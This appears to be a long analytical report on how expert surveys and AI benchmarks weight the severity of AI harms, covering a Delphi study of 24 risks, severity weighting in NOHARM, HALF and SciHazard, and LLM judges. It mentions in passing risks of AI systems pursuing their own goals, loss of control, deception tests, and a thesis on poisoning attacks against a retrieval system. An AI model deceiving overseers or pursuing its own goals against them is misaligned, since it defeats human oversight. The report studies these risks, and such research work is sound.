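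The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. In the later rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers and other panelists' anonymous comments, with an AI-written summary at the top. The form already contained each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Saeri and colleagues did not require the experts to agree on severity, so the results are averages of the panel's answers rather than a consensus.

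### What the panel concluded

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
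| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. The order within this group means very little, because the five averages are within 0.05 of each other on a five-point scale and all the intervals overlap.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Adding these chances up would be a mistake because some of the risks overlap. If an AI system helped somebody make a biological weapon, for example, that could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

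With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at about 12%. Inequality and unemployment was at about 11%, as was power centralisation. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, so its place among the five is less secure than the others.

The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. This may be because they think races between developers are easier to control than, say, inequality. But Saeri and colleagues point out that efforts to reduce the larger risks may already be under way, and that a higher estimate has more room to fall. The experts also had only that one brief description of the mitigations, so one may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law.

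### How the severity scale shapes the ranking

The choice of average affects which risks come out on top. If $q_1$ to $q_5$ are the probabilities that an expert gives to the five levels, the expert's average severity is

$$1q_1 + 2q_2 + 3q_3 + 4q_4 + 5q_5$$

Averaging the severity scores treats the levels as equally spaced, so moving from severe to catastrophic adds as much as moving from negligible to minor. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of killing over a million people and otherwise does negligible harm. Its average severity is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Another risk is certain to cause some injuries but no deaths, so its average is 2.0. The second risk ranks higher, although the first is surely worse.

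The study found a similar but less extreme pattern. The panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. False information still made the top five by average severity, while AI systems with their own goals did not. An evaluator who cared mostly about the worst outcomes would have ranked those systems above false information.

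The descriptions of the levels also matter. A million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy all count as catastrophic. Taken literally, this equates one death with $100,000. The rate also varies between levels. One death corresponds to about $1 million at the top of the "substantial" level and to $10,000 at the top of "severe". Saeri and colleagues don't propose any such exchange rate, and acknowledge that the descriptions may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths.

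Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, partly because some risks already cause over $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss fits no severity level. With the lower figure, cybercrime would presumably have counted as an almost certain catastrophe. They say that small changes in the level descriptions could move individual risks across the 10% line for catastrophe, and that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, but that standard applies to these risks only if the percentages are roughly right as real-world probabilities.

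The written comments show that some experts read the scale in an unexpected way. Comments on both cyberattacks and scams put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast, and claim that losses have already passed it. On that reading, crime continuing at its current level would count as a catastrophe. Another expert, rating AI systems with their own goals, described an AI-designed virus that leaks from a laboratory and kills humanity. Both kinds of answer went into the same five-level scale, so a reader can't tell how much of a figure such as 21% refers to each.

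Press coverage omitted this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons, or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The panel's figure also includes purely financial losses and damage to privacy or democracy, which may involve no deaths.

It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results on a forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes, not just AI. If they would barely change, Grilo suggested, experts may be associating AI with dangers that existed anyway. This worry seems fair for scams and inequality, but it applies much less to the danger of AI systems pursuing their own goals, which would not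 exist without AI.

Harms that don't fit any of the ten areas are harder to rate. Experts had no column for harm to animals or AI systems, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. The instructions told them to use the human rights column and adjust it, which many found difficult. One expert thought it overwhelmingly likely that there was no risk, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the result might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

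### Severity and "top concerns"

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by only 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%).

Some risks ranked very differently on the two questions. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came 20th by severity but 8th as a concern. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts rated severity only in their own areas but could pick any risk as a concern, so they may have picked much-discussed problems outside their expertise because these came to mind more easily. Or they may have cared about something the severity scale doesn't capture.

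Some of the comments support the idea that the scale misses something. One expert chose overreliance because people's judgement might erode gradually and be very hard to recover. None of the ten areas covers that kind of loss well, and it is easier to imagine a cyberattack reaching a threshold than a slow change in how people think. The salience explanation is also plausible, since stories about people who fall in love with chatbots get plenty of attention. One test would be to compare the 111 experts who reported expertise in overreliance with everyone else. If the 111 chose overreliance as a concern at least as often, salience outside people's own fields would be a poor explanation.

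An evaluator who used these results as importance weights would have to choose between the two lists. The severity list seems better for dangers that the scale describes well. But overreliance could get a low weight just because the scale has no column for the harm it causes.

### Ranking research and benchmarks

Other experts have ranked what people should work on, which requires more than a judgement about harm. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. About 10% of them (53 people) did so, in a single round between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

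- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on forecasting new abilities as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second with 20.22, and tests for deception and similar behaviour came third with 20.19. Tightening access controls on AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked far down the list.

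The scores are based on very few people's ratings. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its score would have dropped to 19.83, putting it third. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had published in the listed areas and encouraged them to rate what they knew, so people were often judging their own field. They advise treating the results as directional, and the data don't support a much stronger reading.

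This survey also compares lives with money very differently from the Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of language-model forecasts, gives a third comparison. The final column below is the money divided by the deaths.

| | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
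| Forecasting Research Institute, one of its thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues, "severe harm" | 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |

The highest implied value is 1,000 times the lowest. Relative to deaths, financial losses therefore count much more toward a risk qualifying on the Delphi scale than in the research survey.

In a much less formal ranking posted on an online forum, a group of researchers tried to identify the AI dangers that most need new benchmarks. They started from a list by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, which calculated each danger's expected severity by multiplying a rough probability by a rough severity. They then scored how well existing tests covered each danger, from 0 to 10, and multiplied its expected severity by 10 minus that score.

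Of the dangers the group discussed, loss of control over AI had the highest expected severity, at 30. Online echo chambers, where people's feeds only reinforce their existing views, had 22.5. But the group's figures imply a coverage score of 7 for loss of control and 0 for echo chambers. The need for new tests is the severity multiplied by 10 minus the coverage score, which gives 30 × 3 = 90 for loss of control and 22.5 × 10 = 225 for echo chambers. Loss of control would have ranked higher if its coverage score had been below 2.5. A score of 7 looks high, since the group knew of very few papers on the subject, and they admit that their judgements were subjective. The method is still useful because anyone who disagrees can see which number to change.

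Tractability and existing coverage are good reasons to build one test before another, but they should not affect how much a failure counts once the test exists. A model that helps with a chemical attack does the same damage whether or not other benchmarks already cover chemical weapons.

Evaluators can't use the Delphi ratings directly in a score either, because experts who forecast the harm from a risk combine their guesses about prevalence, failure rate and severity, which an evaluator needs separately. Experts may give a risk a low rating because they expect developers to control it well. If evaluators stopped testing for it because of that rating, developers might stop controlling it well.

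### Who is on the panel, and can they predict?

People who work on AI risk are more likely than other AI researchers to think the risk is large. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is very wide, although safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

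Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety concepts were somewhat less likely to think the risks were overstated, and concluded that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak (−0.23 for one of the concepts), and it could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety. When Field gave participants short articles on AI risk, their views hardly changed.

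The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much the choice of panel can matter. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. At those estimates, a panel with three concerned members for every sceptic would average about 15%, and a panel with the opposite mix about 5%.

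A few high answers can also pull up an average. If eight experts say 2% and two say 60%, the mean is 13.6% and the median is 2%. The Delphi study reports means, and its experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a mean above 10% doesn't necessarily mean that most of them gave an answer above 10%.

Specialists may also be bad at estimating small probabilities. Saeri and colleagues accept that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a gap that large could be the difference between 10% and 1%.

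For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's population. The experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030. This is far lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't contradict it, because the catastrophe would involve roughly 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi threshold, and financial losses wouldn't count. Some of the gap probably also comes from who was on each panel, but the two figures aren't enough to tell how much.

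*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in earlier forecasts, members of the panel behind the 0.3% figure mostly expected much slower progress than the AI company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. The median expert still gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, so even within one panel, the forecast depends a good deal on which expert is asked.

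A larger panel doesn't help much if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $n$ experts is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging the answers of 100 experts is far more reliable than asking one, provided their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is only about as reliable as that of three independent experts. Experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences will have correlated errors, and a Delphi study may increase the correlation by showing them each other's answers. The 95% intervals in the Delphi results measure only how much the average might change with another sample of similar people, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

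These are serious objections, but evaluators have little else to use for rare catastrophes. No AI system has killed a million people, so nobody can calculate how often that happens. An evaluator who relied only on past incidents would give such an event a weight of zero, which almost no expert would defend. Elicitation is less useful where records exist, as they do for some kinds of cybercrime. However, the experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about risks with no history to go on, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

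An evaluator can use that disagreement as the range for a sensitivity analysis. In the earlier example of Models X and Y, severe cases were 1% of the total, and Y was the better choice if one severe failure was worse than 180 minor ones. If some experts put that share at 0.01% instead, the threshold rises to 18,000. A company that considers a severe failure a million times as bad as a minor one should choose Y under either estimate, but one that puts the ratio at 1,000 would need to find out which estimate to believe.

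## Turning severity judgements into numbers

The labels "mild", "moderate" and "severe" rank harms but don't establish how many mild failures equal one severe failure, which a weighted score requires.

An evaluator could number the three levels 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 8 and 24, or 1, 100 and 10,000. All of these put the levels in the right order, but with the first numbering, avoiding three mild failures makes up for one severe failure, and with the last it takes 10,000. Only the ratios matter, so multiplying every number by ten leaves a weighted average unchanged. Adding one to every number does change it, because 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 3 and 4, and a severe failure then counts as much as two mild ones instead of three. The choice to start counting at 1 is therefore also a judgement about harm, though few people would notice they were making it.

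### Where published weights come from

Fewer than half of the safety benchmarks that grade severity cite anything to support their grades, and the numbers assigned to those grades can be even less well supported.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems give safe advice when a general doctor consults a specialist. The researchers adapted 100 real consultations in ten specialties and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in them. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and the middle of the scale is for uncertain cases. A severe rating drops to moderate unless all three physicians gave it.

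The physicians set the severity levels, but Wu and colleagues used a grid search to choose the weights, which were 1:8:24 for mild, moderate and severe harms. They tried many combinations of weights, ranked the AI systems under each one, and compared each ranking with those from neighbouring combinations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. They picked the lowest weights that reached a tau of 0.95, at which rankings from neighbouring combinations agree on about 97.5% of pairs.

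With these weights, leaving out one severe action lowers a system's completeness score as much as leaving out 24 mild ones. Under the unanimity rule, an action that two physicians rate 9 and the third rates 8 gets a weight of 8 instead of 24.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a test of bias, has much flatter weights. It sorts nine uses of language models into three tiers. Medical decisions, legal judgements, recruitment and mental health are weighted 3; education, recommendations and translation are weighted 2; and news summaries and general chatbots are weighted 1. Mekky and colleagues give sensible reasons for this order. They drew on the EU's AI Act, World Health Organization guidance and US employment guidance, and asked whether each harm can be undone, whether it falls on vulnerable people and how quickly it happens. Their only justification for the 3:2:1 ratio is that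 it reflects the relative size of the consequences while keeping the milder uses visible. They describe the weights as value judgements and encourage users to change them.

HALF applies its weights of 3, 2 and 1 to individual datasets. It has six severe datasets, three moderate ones and three mild ones, so the tiers' total weights are 18, 6 and 3, a ratio of 6:2:1. HALF also scores a model on each dataset by comparing it with the other seven models. The scores are therefore about as far apart on a dataset where all eight models are almost equally fair as on one where some are far worse. This means the weight of 3 multiplies a model's relative position, which may have little to do with how much harm its bias would cause.

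Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), also uses 3:2:1 weights. It studies attacks on a question-answering system for UK building regulations, using a benchmark of 150 questions. Questions about life safety, such as the width of escape stairs, have a weight of 3, questions about compliance or property have 2, and the rest have 1. A blind re-rating gave the same weight to only 91 of the 150 questions, with a kappa of 0.226 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The thesis reports the low agreement as a limitation.

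Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, turned a five-level scale directly into a multiplier. SciHazard has 2,400 questions that could help somebody misuse science, and the harm score of an answer is

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

$H$ is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. $R$ is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. $E$ is a rating of how workable the answer's instructions are, and $N$ is a rating of how much the answer adds to what is already public. Both ratings run from 1 to 4.

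The hazard level comes from a table that combines how strictly the law controls a substance or technique with the question's apparent purpose. A question with a purely defensive purpose is always level 1, while one about weaponising a nerve agent is level 5. Three language models applied the table, and experts who applied it to 360 questions chose the same level 91% of the time. This agreement is good support for the order of the levels, but not for the spacing between them. For answers with the same $E$ and $N$, the formula counts five at level 1 as equal to one at level 5.

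Starting the scales at 1 also lets a useless answer outscore a complete and highly novel one. An answer with no workable steps and nothing new has $E = N = 1$, so on a level-5 question it scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25. A complete and highly novel answer to a level-1 question scores 1. If $E$ and $N$ ran from 0 to 3 and the formula divided by 6, the useless answer would score 0.

Li and colleagues compared the SciHazard score with doctoral students' ratings of 173 answers and found close agreement. But they calculated the students' scores with the same formula, so the comparison shows that the program can rate $E$ and $N$ much as specialists do, but not whether a level-5 answer is five times as bad as a level-1 answer. The students also rated each answer's overall harm, and agreed with one another much less on these direct ratings (0.57, where 1 is perfect) than on the formula scores (0.83). Li and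 colleagues see this as a reason to split harm into parts. That seems right, although some of the improvement is probably automatic, because every student's formula score used the same hazard level.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, physicians assign positive points to things an answer should include and negative points to things it should avoid. This comes closer to asking how much worse one failure is than another, since a physician who gives one mistake ten times as many points as another has judged it ten times as bad. These ratios are comparable across cases only if different physicians use the points in the same way.

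| Benchmark | Top level relative to bottom | Origin of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | 24 | Search for stable rankings |
| SciHazard | 5 | Numbering the levels 1 to 5 |
| HALF | 3 | Authors' judgement |
| Construction regulations | 3 | Author's judgement |

All of these ratios are far below 180, the ratio at which Model Y became the better choice in the earlier example, where the company also weighted cases by how often they come up. With any of these ratios, the company would have chosen Model X.

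### What a stable ranking shows

NOHARM's grid search uses the physicians' severity levels and the AI systems' answers, so it provides evidence about the systems rather than about patients. If new research showed that moderate errors do twice as much damage as doctors had believed, but the physicians' ratings stayed the same, the search would still return weights of 1:8:24. Adding 20 new systems to the comparison might change the weights, even though nothing had changed for patients.

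Choosing weights for stability also tends to favour steep ones. When severe errors have an enormous weight, the score depends on almost nothing else, so neighbouring settings produce nearly the same ranking. A ratio of a million to one would be very stable. Taking the lowest weights that reach 0.95 avoids this extreme, but the result then depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.90 might well have produced flatter weights, and 0.99 steeper ones.

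A ranking can also be stable because the same systems do well on everything, as seems true of the DNA models in *GENEB*. In that case, even absurd weights would pass a test of stability.

Stability is still worth knowing about because if a ranking holds under every ratio that reasonable people might propose, nobody has to settle the ratio before choosing a system. The search that produced 1:8:24 is a narrower test, since it compares each setting only with its neighbours. Wu and colleagues don't claim the search measures how bad the harms are, and it's a reasonable way to keep a leaderboard from changing with every small adjustment.

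### When weights change a score

Severity weights raise an error rate if the model tends to fail on the heavier items, and lower it if the model tends to fail on the lighter ones. A short derivation shows by how much. Let $w_i$ be the weight of item $i$, let $e_i$ be 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise, and let a bar stand for the average over all items. The weighted error rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\overline{we}}{\bar{w}}$$

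The covariance of weight and error is $\text{Cov}(w,e) = \overline{we} - \bar{w}\,\bar{e}$. Dividing it by $\bar{w}$ gives the difference between the weighted error rate and the plain one:

$$\frac{\overline{we}}{\bar{w}} - \bar{e} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,e)}{\bar{w}}$$

If errors have no relation to weights, the covariance is zero and even extreme weights leave the error rate where it was.

The weighted failure rate divided by the plain failure rate equals the average weight of the failed items divided by the average weight of all items.

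The construction benchmark has 93 questions with a weight of 3, 50 with a weight of 2 and seven with a weight of 1. The average weight is 386/150 = 2.57. If every failed question had a weight of 3, the weighted error rate would be 3/2.57 = 1.17 times the unweighted one, so weighting can raise the error rate by at most 17%. Across 97 runs, it raised the rate by about 4%, or half a percentage point, on average. The failed questions therefore had an average weight of roughly 2.7.

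The difference was positive in 71 of the 97 runs, but this is weak evidence that the system is worse at life-safety questions. The runs all drew on the same 150 questions, so they are far from independent. Of the 95 runs for which He could calculate an interval, 87 had one that included zero.

Severity weights could have little effect on this benchmark because 62% of its questions already had the top weight. At most, weighting could raise a model's error rate by 17% relative to its unweighted rate. NOHARM's weights of 1:8:24 would increase that maximum to 36%, and no set of weights could bring it above 61%. Weights can matter much more when severe items are rare. In a test with 90 mild items, nine moderate ones and one severe one, a model that fails only the severe item has an unweighted error rate of 1%, but a weighted error rate of 12.9% under the same 1:8:24 weights.

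The identity also implies that the model with the higher plain error rate moves ahead if weighting shifts the two rates in its favour by a combined total larger than the gap between them. In the earlier example, Model Y's plain rate is one percentage point higher than Model X's. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 add 1.1 points to X's rate and take 2.4 points off Y's, a combined shift of 3.5 points, so Y moves ahead.

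Mekky and colleagues report that weighting changed HALF's rankings substantially, but this seems to be a mistake. In their results table, GPT-4.1 is second of eight models with an unweighted score of 60.3, and weighting cuts its score to 47.5. But its 12 dataset scores in the same table average only 48.6. For all eight models, the "unweighted" figure matches the model's score on just one dataset, BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, so somebody may have copied the wrong column. With the correct averages, weighting changes each score by at most about three points. Two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, and GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without weighting.

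### Using only the order

If nobody can defend the numbers, an evaluator might try to do without them. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that they say needs only a ranking by severity. They applied it to 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of harms and controversies involving AI. Each annotation records a kind of harm and a group that suffered it.

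Vei and colleagues rank nine groups by severity, with artists and content creators at the bottom, government near the top and the general public above it. They call this order illustrative and invite users to replace it. Because the ranking is of victims instead of injuries, a worker's death caused by a machine would count as less severe than a misleading political advert shown to the public.

For each kind of harm, they plot the severity of the groups against the cumulative share of annotations and take the area under the curve. If there are $M$ groups and $\bar{r}$ is the average rank of the groups harmed, the area works out as

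$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\bar{r} - 0.5}{M}$$

The score is therefore the average rank on a different scale, so like the Delphi panel's average severity, it treats every step between severity levels as the same size. Suppose there are three levels, mild, moderate and severe. Half of one category's harms are mild and half are severe, while every harm in another category is moderate. Both have an average rank of 2, so they tie, but the order of the levels alone doesn't determine which category is worse. If the levels are worth 1, 8 and 24, the first category is worse, with an average of 12.5 against 8. If they are worth 1, 20 and 24, the second is worse, with 20 against 12.5.

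Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial harms scored lowest, at 0.51. To test these results, Vei and colleagues swapped one, two or five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups at a time. The average rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. They also calculated the highest and lowest score each kind of harm could get under any order of the groups. Political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, and financial harms from 0.35 to 0.67.

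A few swaps between neighbours leave most of the order intact, so the first test shows only that the ranking holds up under small disagreements. The second test suggests that a serious disagreement about whose harm matters most might change it substantially. Political harms score highest largely because they fall mostly on the groups that Vei and colleagues placed at the top.

Two models can sometimes be compared using only the order of the severity levels. The comparison uses three counts for each model: severe failures, severe and moderate failures together, and all failures. If one model's count is no higher than the other's on all three, it does at least as well under any weights that rise with severity. With 100 items at each level, Model X has 4, 6 and 8 failures on these counts and Model Y has 1, 5 and 11. Y does better on the first two and X on the third, so the order alone isn't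 enough to rank them.

Without distances between severity levels, an evaluator often can't say which model is better overall when one does better on severe failures and the other on mild ones, which is when a buyer most needs help. The evaluator also can't multiply severity by prevalence to get expected harm. The AI Harmonics score leaves out frequency as well, because it uses shares rather than counts within each kind of harm, so a kind with three reports could score the same as one with 300.

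### Trying other weights

When ranking failures by severity isn't enough, a sensitivity analysis can show how much the result depends on the ratio between the weights. HALF's published scores provide an example, although the models are old. With 3:2:1 weights, Claude 4 beats o4-mini by 60.7 to 58.5. With NOHARM's weights, o4-mini leads by about 61.7 to 60.0 because it has the higher total on the severe datasets. If the lower two weights stay at 1 and 2, o4-mini takes the lead when the severe weight reaches about 5.

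A break-even point like this is more useful than a few alternative rankings because readers can compare it with their own views. Here they only need to decide whether bias in a medical or legal decision is more than about five times as bad as bias in a news summary. Many people would say it is, so Claude 4's first place looks fragile.

The range of weights should come from people who might reasonably disagree. An evaluator could ask doctors and patients how many mild errors they would accept to prevent one severe error and use the spread of their answers. Testing only weights close to 1:8:24 would miss most of that disagreement.

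The analysis should also cover the severity levels themselves. In the construction benchmark, the second rating changed the weight of 59 questions, and trying other values for 3:2:1 would not reveal this. NOHARM could check what happens if two of three physicians are enough to rate an action severe. It did test some other choices, such as penalizing long answers and leaving out whole types of action, and these made little difference to the ranking.

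### Separate results and minimum standards

An evaluator can also publish a result for each category and leave out the total. NOHARM partly does this by reporting severe harm separately. Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. These figures depend on the physicians' ratings but not on the 1:8:24 weighting, so a hospital can use them without accepting anyone's judgement of how much worse one category of harm is than another.

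Reporting refusals and answers separately can show differences that an overall harm score hides. In SciHazard, OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of the hazardous questions and had an average harm score of 0.60 across all of them. GPT-5.4 refused 19% and scored 1.44, so o3 looks much safer. But on the questions they answered, o3 averaged 3.37 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.78. Someone worried about users getting around refusals might therefore prefer GPT-5.4.

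The drawback of reporting failure rates separately is that buyers still have to choose a model, and with 40 rates to compare, they will probably weigh them in their heads, less consistently than a formula would. Companies can also advertise whichever results make their models look best.

For the most severe failures, an evaluator can set a minimum standard that a model must meet before its total score counts. If the limit for severe failures is 2%, Model X fails with 4% and Model Y passes with 1%, even though X does better on minor cases. A points system like HealthBench's is less strict, because an answer can offset the points it loses for something dangerous with points it gains elsewhere.

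A minimum standard replaces the ratio with a limit, which somebody also has to choose. If the limit is 5%, both models pass, and X wins on equal weights. A limit also gives a developer no reason to reduce severe failures further once a model meets it, so those failures should still count in the total. A 2% limit would separate models with true failure rates of 1.9% and 2.1%, even though they are practically the same, and the test would need a great many severe items to distinguish them.

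These problems seem manageable. For harms that nobody would accept in exchange for better email summaries, a limit is easier to defend than a ratio of 3 or 24. A company could apply the limit first, then rank the remaining models by a weighted total and publish the ratio at which the top-ranked model changes.

Where a model can meet the limit by refusing everything, the evaluation also needs a minimum for helpfulness. An evaluator could set one using SciHazard's 600 harmless questions with alarming vocabulary. Medicine is different because failing to answer can itself cause harm. More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems tested.

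## Language models as judges of importance and harm

Physicians rated every action in NOHARM, but few evaluators can afford that much expert time. Many instead use an LLM judge, a language model that rates the outputs, errors or harms of AI systems.

In evaluations, language models propose what to test, rate how much a claim or an error matters, and rate how harmful an outcome is. AutoBencher uses a model to propose tests, and the model tends to suggest well-known topics. A model may be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. It only has to understand the question to see that "eight" is the main point of an answer about the number of planets, but to rate the harm of a stereotype, it has to judge who gets hurt and how badly, which people disagree about.

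### Which claims in an answer matter

A common way to check a long answer is to split it into short claims, look up each one in a trusted source and report the share the source supports. A program called FActScore works this way and gives every claim equal weight. If a chatbot says the solar system has nine planets and adds 21 true statements about the planets, it scores 95%.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of scores called VITAL to fix this. GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, without considering whether it is true. The VITAL scores use only the vital claims. The strictest version flags an answer if any vital claim is wrong.

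To test VITAL, they took 6,733 questions from six existing datasets and had GPT-4o answer each one in a paragraph. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of every answer, one that leaves out the most important piece of information and one that gets it wrong. In an answer about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, the false copy has "Sioux" in place of "Apache" in the first sentence. These are the results for questions with a single right answer:

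| | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, counting all (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Correct claims, counting vital ones only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with a wrong vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers that lack a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Falsifying the key fact lowers the ordinary score by six points and the VITAL score by 24, so VITAL is much more sensitive to the errors that matter. The strict version catches almost 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flags 45% of the originals. If half the answers were falsified, about a third of the flagged ones would be unaltered. Some of those may still contain errors, since GPT-4o wrote the originals too.

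Omissions are harder to detect, because checking the claims in an answer can't reveal a missing one. Wanner and colleagues therefore compared each answer with a list of facts that GPT-4o extracted from source documents. The share of answers missing at least one vital fact rose only from 54% to 68% when GPT-4o removed the key fact. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures what answers leave out, and assigns the expected facts different levels of importance.

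VITAL has less of an advantage on open-ended requests, such as those for a biography. Falsifying the key fact in these answers lowers the VITAL score by seven points and the ordinary score by five. It isn't obvious whether a person's job matters more than their birthplace, and GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital, compared with four for single-answer questions.

Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least. They left these weights out of the main scores because the method assumes that every claim matters strictly more than the next one down. They describe how to find better weights as an open question and say the answer would have to reflect what users want.

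The test could miss GPT-4o's mistakes about importance because the same model chose which fact to falsify, decided which claims were vital and checked the answers. If it wrongly ranked a drug's approval date as more important than its dose, it would falsify the date, label the date as vital and then detect the error. That seems unlikely for a question like the one about Geronimo, where the main point is obvious, but it could easily happen where importance is a matter of opinion.

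### Which stereotypes models rate as less harmful

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of harm with people's. The researchers first had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and the model made up the rest. The researchers then listed every pair of traits that appeared together at least twice as often as expected, if the pairing was unlikely to be due to chance.

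The list has 1,580 of these associations. Some are harmless, such as older characters being retired, and others are familiar stereotypes, such as Jewish characters working in finance. The researchers asked 247 people in the UK how strongly they agreed that an association reinforces a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About eight people rated each association. The 23 models that wrote the stories answered the same question three times each.

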